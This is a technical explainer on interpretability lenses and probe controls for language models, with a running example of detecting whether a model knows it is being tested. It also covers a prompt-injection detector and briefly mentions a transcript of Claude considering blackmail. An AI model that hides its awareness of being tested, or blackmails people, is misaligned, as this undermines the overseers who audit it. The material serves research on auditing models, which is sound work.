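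A second intervention is harder to explain that way. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer to 6, a token that neither direction stands for. On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit lens's and tuned lens's directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

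The "ant" direction might still contain some of the "6" direction. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' directions directly at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

### Better predictions from a constant

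In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings, but the tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues traced this advantage to the constant vector $b_\ell$. The learned matrix was effectively the identity at these layers, so the two lenses' token directions were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and removing the constant made their readings nearly identical.

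The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from adding the same vector to every activation. This vector can improve predictions by favouring tokens that are common in all text, but it contains no information about the current input. Training in the original recipe starts from the identity matrix, so a matrix that training barely changed would also be close to the identity. In either case, better prediction in an early layer is not evidence that the layer contains the predicted token.

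This suggests an easy control when "test" rises in a tuned lens at an early layer. Belrose and colleagues describe a simpler lens that learns only the constant, as a step towards the full method. If "test" rises just as much under that lens, the learned matrix did not contribute to the finding.

### When the output is the question

The tuned lens is the right tool for measuring how well the model's final output can be predicted from a given layer. It works on models where the logit lens fails, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and is much less biased towards particular tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also transferred well to Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. On chat data, Belrose and colleagues found no significant difference between that lens and one trained on Vicuna itself.

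"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" uses the lens to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions that try to make a model ignore its task. The detector records how Pythia-12B's predicted answer changes from layer to layer and flags prompts whose trajectories look unlike normal ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one version of this detector had an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. However, a method without a lens, which measures how unusual a middle-layer activation is, also scored 1.00 on BoolQ, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of nine tasks.

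Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's reading, then removed them from the model's activations. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens uses directions that matter to the model, and it is compatible with Anthropic's result. In the toy example, the coordinate for "Mars" matters to both the regression lens and the model, but it would be a mistake to label that coordinate "red".

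A tuned lens can also show whether a result from the logit lens is an artefact of the format mismatch. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses trained on separate questions. The results did not change significantly, though the check used a single training run and only some of the layers.

For evaluation awareness, the tuned lens is suited to measuring how early one can predict that the model's output will state that it is being tested. The Jacobian lens is the better choice if the model may represent a test without mentioning it, because a lens trained on the output will favour whatever the output contains instead.

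### Why a derivative might show less of what comes later

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) explains the difference between the lenses by what each one estimates. Regression estimates what the final layer will probably contain, given that the model is now thinking about basketball, so the reading includes associated concepts that later layers will compute. A derivative measures which outputs would become more likely if the model thought about basketball very slightly more. Such a small change does not switch any later steps on or off, so the lens mostly shows what is already in the activation.

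The toy example follows this reasoning only because $a$ is always at a flat part of the step. If the later layers instead computed $b=a$, the derivative would be 1 and the Jacobian lens would also show "red". The argument therefore works best where later layers behave like switches and activations stay away from the switching point.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a condition under which the advantage disappears completely. Write $f(h)$ for the later state as a function of the current activation. If activations follow a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

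$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope, so averaging the derivative, which involves no optimisation, gives the same matrix as fitting the regression. If $a$ in the toy example instead follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as before, many values fall on the steep part of the step. Both slopes for "red" are then about 0.79, and the derivative lens shows "red" too.

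Real activations are far from normally distributed. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the argument on these grounds in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, pointing out that a few coordinates of a transformer's activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This leaves room for the Jacobian lens to be useful, because it can differ from least-squares regression only if activations are not normally distributed. But the difference may not always favour the concepts the model has already computed.

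Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account, based on what survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the middle layer, they show that

$$\|J_\ell v\| = s(v)\,\rho_{\text{position}}(v)\,\rho_{\text{context}}(v).$$

Here $s(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on later activations. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts. If a concept's effect reverses in half of all contexts, its context factor is zero, however large the effect is in each of them. A document's topic should score high on consistency across positions, while grammatical information that changes with every word should score low.

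In four open models, the Jacobian lens's leading directions had more consistent effects than random directions. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which they could control each factor. The lens generally ranked the hidden variables in the order the formula predicted, although its readings were noisier when the researchers varied the agreement across contexts.

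This makes a null result from the Jacobian lens hard to interpret. "Test" could be missing because the model does not represent it, or because its effect depends too much on the situation. Petrowitsch and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights.

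### The target still matters without training

In the comparison on Claude, the Jacobian lens differed from the tuned lens in two ways. It uses derivatives, and it measures effects on all later positions, whereas the tuned lens learns to predict only the next token. Nanda notes that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens, and he attributes the rest of the full lens's advantage to the later positions. For example, "basketball" is quite likely to come up soon after "Michael Jordan", though it is unlikely to be the next word.

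On Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, later positions seem to matter less. Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position at which the lens's top ten tokens included the intermediate concept. Averaged over the six kinds of task, the count was 18.7 for the full lens and 17.1 for a version restricted to the current position. It is therefore still unclear how much of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from using derivatives. A lens trained by regression to predict later positions would help separate the effect of derivatives from that of later positions, but Anthropic's three-way comparison did not include one.

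The choice of target layer also affects the reading. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the derivatives up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a more serious problem in models that run the same layers several times. A lens aimed at the final state, as on a standard transformer, gave no usable readings on either of the looped models tested. The researchers then changed only the target, to one that the current activation could still influence. Interventions along the new lenses' directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

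### Replications on open models

Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. They wrote new test sets because the original ones did not suit the model. They compared the lens with the logit lens and with readings and swaps that used the answer itself.

The multilingual and typo results replicated, both in reading the concept and in intervening on it to change the output. The association scores were low, but Nanda counts that result as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and the top tokens were often relevant. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda suggests may be due to the weaker model or a mistake in the experiment.

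The result on multi-step facts was also disappointing, because swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect and swapping the answer's direction always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Swapping "France" could then work just because it also moves the activation along the "Paris" direction. Gurnee and colleagues' timing check made this explanation unlikely on Claude, so the evidence for unspoken intermediate steps is weaker on Qwen.

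Nanda still concludes that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but expects it to miss concepts and produce many false positives. The replication did not include a tuned lens, so it does not independently test Anthropic's claim that training on the output hides intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues also found intermediate concepts in Qwen3-8B on all six kinds of task, including poetry, but compared versions of the Jacobian lens only with one another.

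In an informal replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token at each of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Averaging over more text did not help. Leaving out the first tokens of each prompt improved the Jacobian lens's ranks up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

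The Jacobian lens's worse next-token prediction on GPT-2 is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because it also came last at that task on Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Its worse prediction of the five tokens after that is a bigger problem, since its average includes effects on later positions. The replication did not test whether either lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept, so that question remains open for small models.

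The GPT-2 tests also showed a problem with judging a lens by the rank of the correct token. A version that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by returning them whatever the input. Anyone who builds a new lens should therefore also look at which tokens it returns. Nanda also recommends giving the model questions it can answer without writing out its reasoning, and checking whether the lens shows the intermediate concepts the model is known to need.

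### Concepts that take more than one token

All three lenses score only single tokens. On a transcript of Claude considering blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragment "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. A model's concept of being tested may have no single-token name, so the absence of "test" and "exam" from a reading does not show that the concept is absent.

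Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to cover longer words. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each led up to one of them without using it. For each word $w$, they averaged the model's activations at the end of its passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference of means with a correction for how activations usually vary. The score for a word is the activation's score along $t_w$.

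On 126 multi-step prompts with intermediate concepts one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens's success fell sharply as the concepts got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. For example, the template lens found "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens showed only "phot". The two lenses performed about equally well on single-token concepts. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

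That near-tie is some evidence that finding intermediate concepts doesn't require derivatives. The template lens is a linear predictor of the next word, and by Stein's lemma it approximates the Jacobian lens under the normal-distribution assumption. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too soon in early layers. Its directions come from a formula, not an optimiser, but the formula still solves a prediction problem because it gives the linear direction that best separates passages leading up to $w$ from the rest.

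The template lens also ranks a few words high on many transcripts where they have no apparent relevance, and the researchers simply removed those words from the list. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens can find only words that someone thought to include. An auditor could add "evaluation" or "red-teaming" to the list, but should check the new templates on ordinary conversations first. The passages used to build them may share a topic or a style as well as the word they lead up to.

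## Control tasks: measuring what a probe can learn by itself

If a probe separates tests from ordinary use with 95% accuracy, some of that score may come from memorising. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang used control tasks, in which they trained the same probe again on random labels. They studied grammatical labels for single words. The method also works for current language models, but the researcher first has to decide which shortcut the probe is likely to take, and it often isn't word identity.

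### A random label for every word

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in a sentence a tag such as "noun" or "verb". Many English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can do well without finding any grammar in the activations. It only has to identify each word and output the tag that word had in the training data.

To measure how far this gets a probe, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag $C(v)$ for every distinct word $v$. They used the same 45 tags as the real task, with roughly the same frequencies. Each occurrence $x_i$ of a word then received that word's tag, whatever the sentence:

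$$y_i^{\text{control}} = C(x_i).$$

If "light" happens to draw "verb", it counts as a verb both in "a light meal" and in "the light went out". Hewitt and Liang trained a fresh probe of the same design on these labels, tested it on held-out sentences, and subtracted its accuracy from that of the original probe:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

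The labels have to be random so that grammatical information in the network's representations can't help the probe predict them. Each word also has to keep the same label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe of any size could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation. With fixed labels, a probe that memorises perfectly will correctly label every test word that appeared in training and guess the rest.

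Matching the label frequencies matters because a probe can gain accuracy just by guessing common labels. Nadaf ran into this problem when testing whether a small non-linear probe could read an object's colour from a Llama model. The correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2%, so the first result was not evidence that the probe had succeeded.

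Some tasks, such as finding which word each word depends on, have no fixed list of labels. For this task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### What probes memorised on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. On its first layer, they obtained these percentages for part-of-speech tags:

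| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe's 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe of that size can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so linear probes can memorise too. On the dependency task, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored slightly higher on the random rules (93.0%) than on the real grammar (92.3%).

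At the time, the most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs and hidden units during training. Dropout did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. With 40% dropout, selectivity on part-of-speech tags fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. On the dependency task, it rose from −0.7 to 0.7 with one hidden layer and fell from 1.9 to 1.3 with two. Dropout did raise the linear probe's selectivity on part-of-speech tags, from 26.0 to 29.8.

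The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often tagged names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and learned to combine them. If so, the combination didn't come from ELMo. But the same probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, so its extra capacity also helped.

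Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers in opposite orders. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so by accuracy the first layer looks slightly better at representing parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Selectivity rose because accuracy on the random tags fell by 6 points, from 71.2% to 65.2%, while accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.6 points. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a clue. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

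These numbers are dated, and 26 points should not serve as a pass mark. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of control on RoBERTa, a transformer, using a probe with one hidden layer. They got 96% on the real tags and 63% on the random ones, a selectivity of 33 points, compared with 4.5 for Hewitt and Liang's comparable probe. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and they stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real task had needed. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels may take longer than learning a rule, so stopping then could by itself raise selectivity.

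### Finding the right shortcut

A control based on word identity can mislead when word identity is not the main shortcut. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used such controls for 12 properties in two Pythia models, at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative throughout for two of the properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Both depend on the rest of the sentence, so a random label for each word was easier for a probe to learn than the real answer. The negative values do not show that the models lacked the information, and selectivity on both properties rose steadily during training.

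The opposite problem arose when Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict how common a pair or triple of tokens is. Their training and test sets shared no pairs or triples, so memorised labels were useless on the test set. The control probe did worse than a constant guess, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. A control can measure memorising only if memorised labels could help on the test data.

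For a probe that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, they tied the control labels to the last token before the verb. They also measured how well that token alone predicts the verb's number, without any activations. Guessing this way was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. A baseline like this takes little compute and helps a researcher choose a control before training any probes.

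*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, skips the control on the grounds that token identity gives a probe no basis for the task. That may be true, but a probe could still use another cue, such as word length.

Other studies assign a random label to each example. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models for the letter of the answer they will give, draws a random letter from A to D for each question. If the test questions are new to the probe, a control probe of any size will score about 25%, so selectivity is accuracy minus chance. This control can catch a faulty pipeline, but it cannot show that the probe used a shortcut.

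For labels that apply to a whole prompt, the likely shortcuts are its topic, its template and its wording. Researchers often try to remove these from the data instead of measuring them:

- *CG-Probes* (2026) grades questions from hospital patients. A question about liver metastases and one about parking differ in grade, but also in topic, so the researchers paired each question with a higher-graded one on the same topic. They also kept each cluster of topics entirely within the training, validation or test set.
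- *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) looks for a sign in the activations that a problem contains an error. The researchers held out whole base problems, so that no template appeared in both training and test. They also trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth.
- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) keeps the morally loaded verb the same in both sentences of a pair, so the verb cannot give away the answer. The probe still scored 0.85 on sentence constructions it had not seen in training.

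Testing a probe on held-out templates keeps it from scoring well by memorising templates, but it does not remove a cue that many templates share. If every test in the data is a multiple-choice question, the probe can still use the multiple-choice layout when one benchmark is held out. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a classifier that is given only short fragments of the input text and no activations. If that classifier does as well as the probe, surface wording is enough to explain the probe's score.

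### Controls for position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control task to a shortcut unrelated to words. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B reason step by step on 25 tasks and stored the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

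A linear probe predicted these labels on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so the probe could have estimated each activation's position in the reasoning and predicted the usual success rate at that point.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control gives each position one random label, shared by every question, so position has the role that word identity has in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. Position 10, for example, keeps its true success rate, but the questions labeled as successes there are random.

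| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels by position. The within-position control measures how much a probe gains from the link between position and success in the data. Its scores of 0.552 and 0.532 are close to chance (0.5), so that link explains little of the probes' performance.

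The distinction matters for single tasks. When Qwen had to track three shuffled objects, the probe scored 0.802, the origin control 0.711 and the within-position control 0.532. The probe could have memorised labels by position fairly well, but doing so would have helped little with the real labels. A researcher who ran only the origin control would see a selectivity of 0.091 and might discard a good result. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524 and its selectivity was close to zero against both controls, so discarding that result would have been right.

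Neither control accounts for question difficulty. A model may recover the answer to an easy question from almost any activation, so a probe that recognises easy questions would beat both controls. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same question would measure this effect, because each question would keep its success rate.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related control on networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. The control moves the whole series of labels from one input sequence to another, which preserves any link between label and position. Control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy possible from position alone. On two of the three tasks, the real probes were right at least 99.9% of the time, so position cannot account for their success.

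### A control for the "being tested" probe

For evaluation awareness, the main suspect is layout. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts. Half have an exam layout, and 400 of these are tests. The other half have a chat layout, and 100 of these are tests. A probe that reads nothing except layout will call every exam-style prompt a test and every chat-style prompt ordinary use, and it will be right 80% of the time. Its selectivity depends entirely on how the researcher shuffles the labels:

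| Control | Control accuracy | Selectivity of the layout-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels across all prompts | about 50% | about 30 points |
| Shuffle labels within each layout | about 80% | about 0 points |

With the first control, a probe that detects only layout looks like a good probe for tests. The second control preserves the link between layout and label, so the control probe can use that link too. A probe that found something beyond layout and reached 95% accuracy would have a selectivity of about 15 points against the second control.

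The within-layout shuffle only works if each layout contains both tests and ordinary requests. In the first training set Devbunova used, each layout had only one label, so shuffling within a layout would change no labels, and selectivity would be zero however accurate the probe. Zero would be the correct result, because such data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

An auditor could build a better control in these steps:

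1. Write each base task in several layouts, and in each layout write one version that is a test and one that is an ordinary request. The 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used follow part of this plan. Both prompts in a pair contain the same base task and match in style, length and topic.
2. Compare the lengths of the two classes. Devbunova's benchmark items had a median of 248 characters and the raw chat requests only 113, which a probe could have used, so Devbunova resampled the requests to match.
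3. Keep all versions of a base task together in either the training set or the test set.
4. Train the probe on the real labels, then on labels shuffled within each combination of layout and topic. Repeat the shuffle, since one draw can be lucky. *Refit the Probe* uses ten.
5. If there are dozens of layouts, also train a probe on one random label per layout, to learn how easily it could memorise them. With only two layouts this control is useless, because giving them different labels just asks the probe to tell the layouts apart.
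6. Report the real score and each control score, as well as the differences.

Rewriting prompts can introduce a new cue. Devbunova used a language model to turn chat requests into benchmark items, and some of the rewrites included an answer. The first probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had hidden part of the probe's dependence on layout.

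Researchers should also try the probe on test prompts from outside its training data. Neither of Devbunova's probes, including the one trained on mixed layouts, classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. Those prompts are tests because they come from benchmarks, so labeling either probe "evaluation" would be too broad, whatever its selectivity.

Deciding what counts as a shortcut is also difficult. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models themselves classify the prompts in Devbunova's mixed dataset. The best of 32 model runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on this dataset because it relied on layout, and it misclassified almost all the ordinary requests in benchmark layout. If a model treats every prompt in benchmark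 layout as a test, a probe that reads layout may be tracking the model's own judgement, even where that judgement is mistaken. A within-layout control would subtract this signal too.

So the researcher has to choose between claiming that the activations show whether a prompt is a test and claiming that they show whether the model identifies it as one. Nearly all these datasets label prompts by their source, which suits only the first claim. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. To get labels for the second claim, they trained a model to print a marker when it identifies a prompt as a test. Existing linear probes did not reliably predict the marker.

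### Control accuracy also depends on the network

The main objection to Hewitt and Liang's method is that their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is not quite true. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden units, and a learned prompt, which consists of 200 trained vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

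| Method | GPT-2: real tags | GPT-2: random tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. It was lower on the network with random weights, by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the probe with hidden units and 67 for the learned prompt. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe first has to tell the words apart, which is easier with some activations than with others.

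The effect can also go the other way. Hewitt and Liang included a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Their linear probe learned 75.7% of the random tags from this version, compared with 71.2% from the first layer of the trained model.

The objection shows that control accuracy is not a property of the probe alone. It is a weaker argument against subtracting control accuracy, because in an audit we want to know how much a given probe could gain from a shortcut on a given network. In explaining the two ELMo layers, Hewitt and Liang already assume that some activations make memorising easier than others. On GPT-2, selectivity for the two ordinary probes also fell to 2 or 3 points on random weights, as it should, since there is little grammar to find there.

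What does become unsafe is comparing selectivity across networks, layers or very different methods without looking at both accuracies. By selectivity, the learned prompt is the worst of the three methods on GPT-2. Yet it is also the one that learned least from the random network, where it did barely better than always guessing the commonest tag. A likely reason is that the prompt works through all of GPT-2's layers, so on the trained network it can use their capacity to memorise. Li and colleagues favour prompting on the strength of the random-weights result, and a researcher who had run only the control task would have rejected it. (Measures of description length, which charge a probe for its own complexity, are another way to compare methods.)

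Li and colleagues' control also shows why a control task should match the real task's label frequencies. Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.6% on their real task and 6.6% on their control. This 6-point difference is enough to explain the learned prompt's selectivity of 5.5 on random weights.

### What low and high selectivity support

Low selectivity means that the shortcut could explain most of the probe's score, but the probe may not have used it, and the network may still have the property. Barez and colleagues note that researchers then cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. The sensible next step is a more restricted probe or better data. Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of 4.5, but a 10-unit version kept almost all of the accuracy on the real task while memorising much less.

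High selectivity supports the claim that the activations contain information about the label beyond the shortcut in the control, in a form this kind of probe can read. Because each control covers only the shortcut built into it, high selectivity does not justify the stronger conclusion Barez and colleagues draw, that the activations genuinely encode the property. The layout detector in the made-up example had a selectivity of 30 points against the wrong control. A report should therefore name the shortcut, for example "selectivity of 15 points against labels shuffled within layout and topic".

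High selectivity does not show that the model uses the information, even if the control is perfect. Deleting every layer after layer 15 would not change the scores of a layer 15 probe or its control, because the activations at layer 15 do not depend on later layers. The scores therefore provide no evidence of what the model does next with those activations.

Li and colleagues found that the linguistic properties easiest to read from GPT-2 were not the ones that mattered most to its predictions. For each of five properties, they identified the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that were most useful for reading it, removed them, and measured how much the model's loss at predicting text rose. Part of speech was the easiest property to read, with an accuracy of 94.3%, but removing its heads raised the loss by 3.79, less than for named entities (4.22) or for which expressions refer to the same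 thing (3.97). Removing random heads raised the loss by 3.52, and each removal probably destroyed other information too, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, because a readable property may matter little to a model's output, an auditor who wants to know whether a model acts on a signal that it is being tested would need to intervene on that signal as well as read it.

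## Choosing the size and the training data of a probe

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and their probe with 1,000 hidden units labelled parts of speech almost equally well on ELMo, so accuracy gave no reason to choose between them. Many researchers would choose the linear one because it can memorise less. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues instead for using whichever probe performs best, however large it is.

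### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a measurement of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper limit on it. The probe's expected loss on new data, in bits, equals $H(T\mid R)$ plus a penalty for the probe's own errors, and that penalty is never negative. Therefore

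$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R),$$

where $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's loss. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore contain about 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or more. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given 3.11, and the difference would have been the probe's fault.

On this view, a probe can learn the task only from information in the activations, so it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

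### What the input already settles

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, says that processing data cannot add information. A network computes its activations from the input sentence $S$, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can be recovered from them, and the inequality also holds in the other direction. The two quantities are then equal:

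$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives different sentences different activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for standard transformer language models. A perfect part-of-speech probe would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its parts of speech, which is a fact about English. The result would be the same for any network with this property, including an untrained one. Likewise, a perfect probe for "this prompt is a test" would measure how well anyone could tell from the text.

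The remaining question is how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experiment shows why it matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activation determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's activation cannot contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. BERT's estimates were lower because it was difficult to learn to read its activations from limited data.

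The best-performing probe is the right choice for estimating how much information is present or for building a detector. But the theorem lets us mostly work out how much information is present before training a probe, so an auditor studying a model's representations usually needs to know what is easy to read. A probe's size is a crude measure of this ease, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough, and the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no fitted weights.

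### Counting effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that counts effort as well as accuracy. Suppose a sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe $p$, sending the label $y$ for activation $x$ would take $-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability close to 1. But the receiver starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one.

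The online code does this by having both sides train the probe as the labels arrive. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on those examples and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on up to the last example, $t_S = n$:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}.$$

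Here $s$ indexes the blocks, $j$ indexes the examples within a block, and $p_{s-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $t_{s-1}$ examples. A probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits to encode the later blocks.

Suppose we have 800 prompts, each labelled "test" or "ordinary use", and two sets of activations, A and B. After training on all 800 prompts, the probes on both sets reach 98% accuracy on new prompts. The probe on set A learns the pattern from 100 examples, while the probe on set B needs most of the 800. For simplicity, we assume that each probe gives every correct label in a block of prompts the same probability.

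| Labels sent | Set A: probability of the correct label | Bits | Set B: probability of the correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
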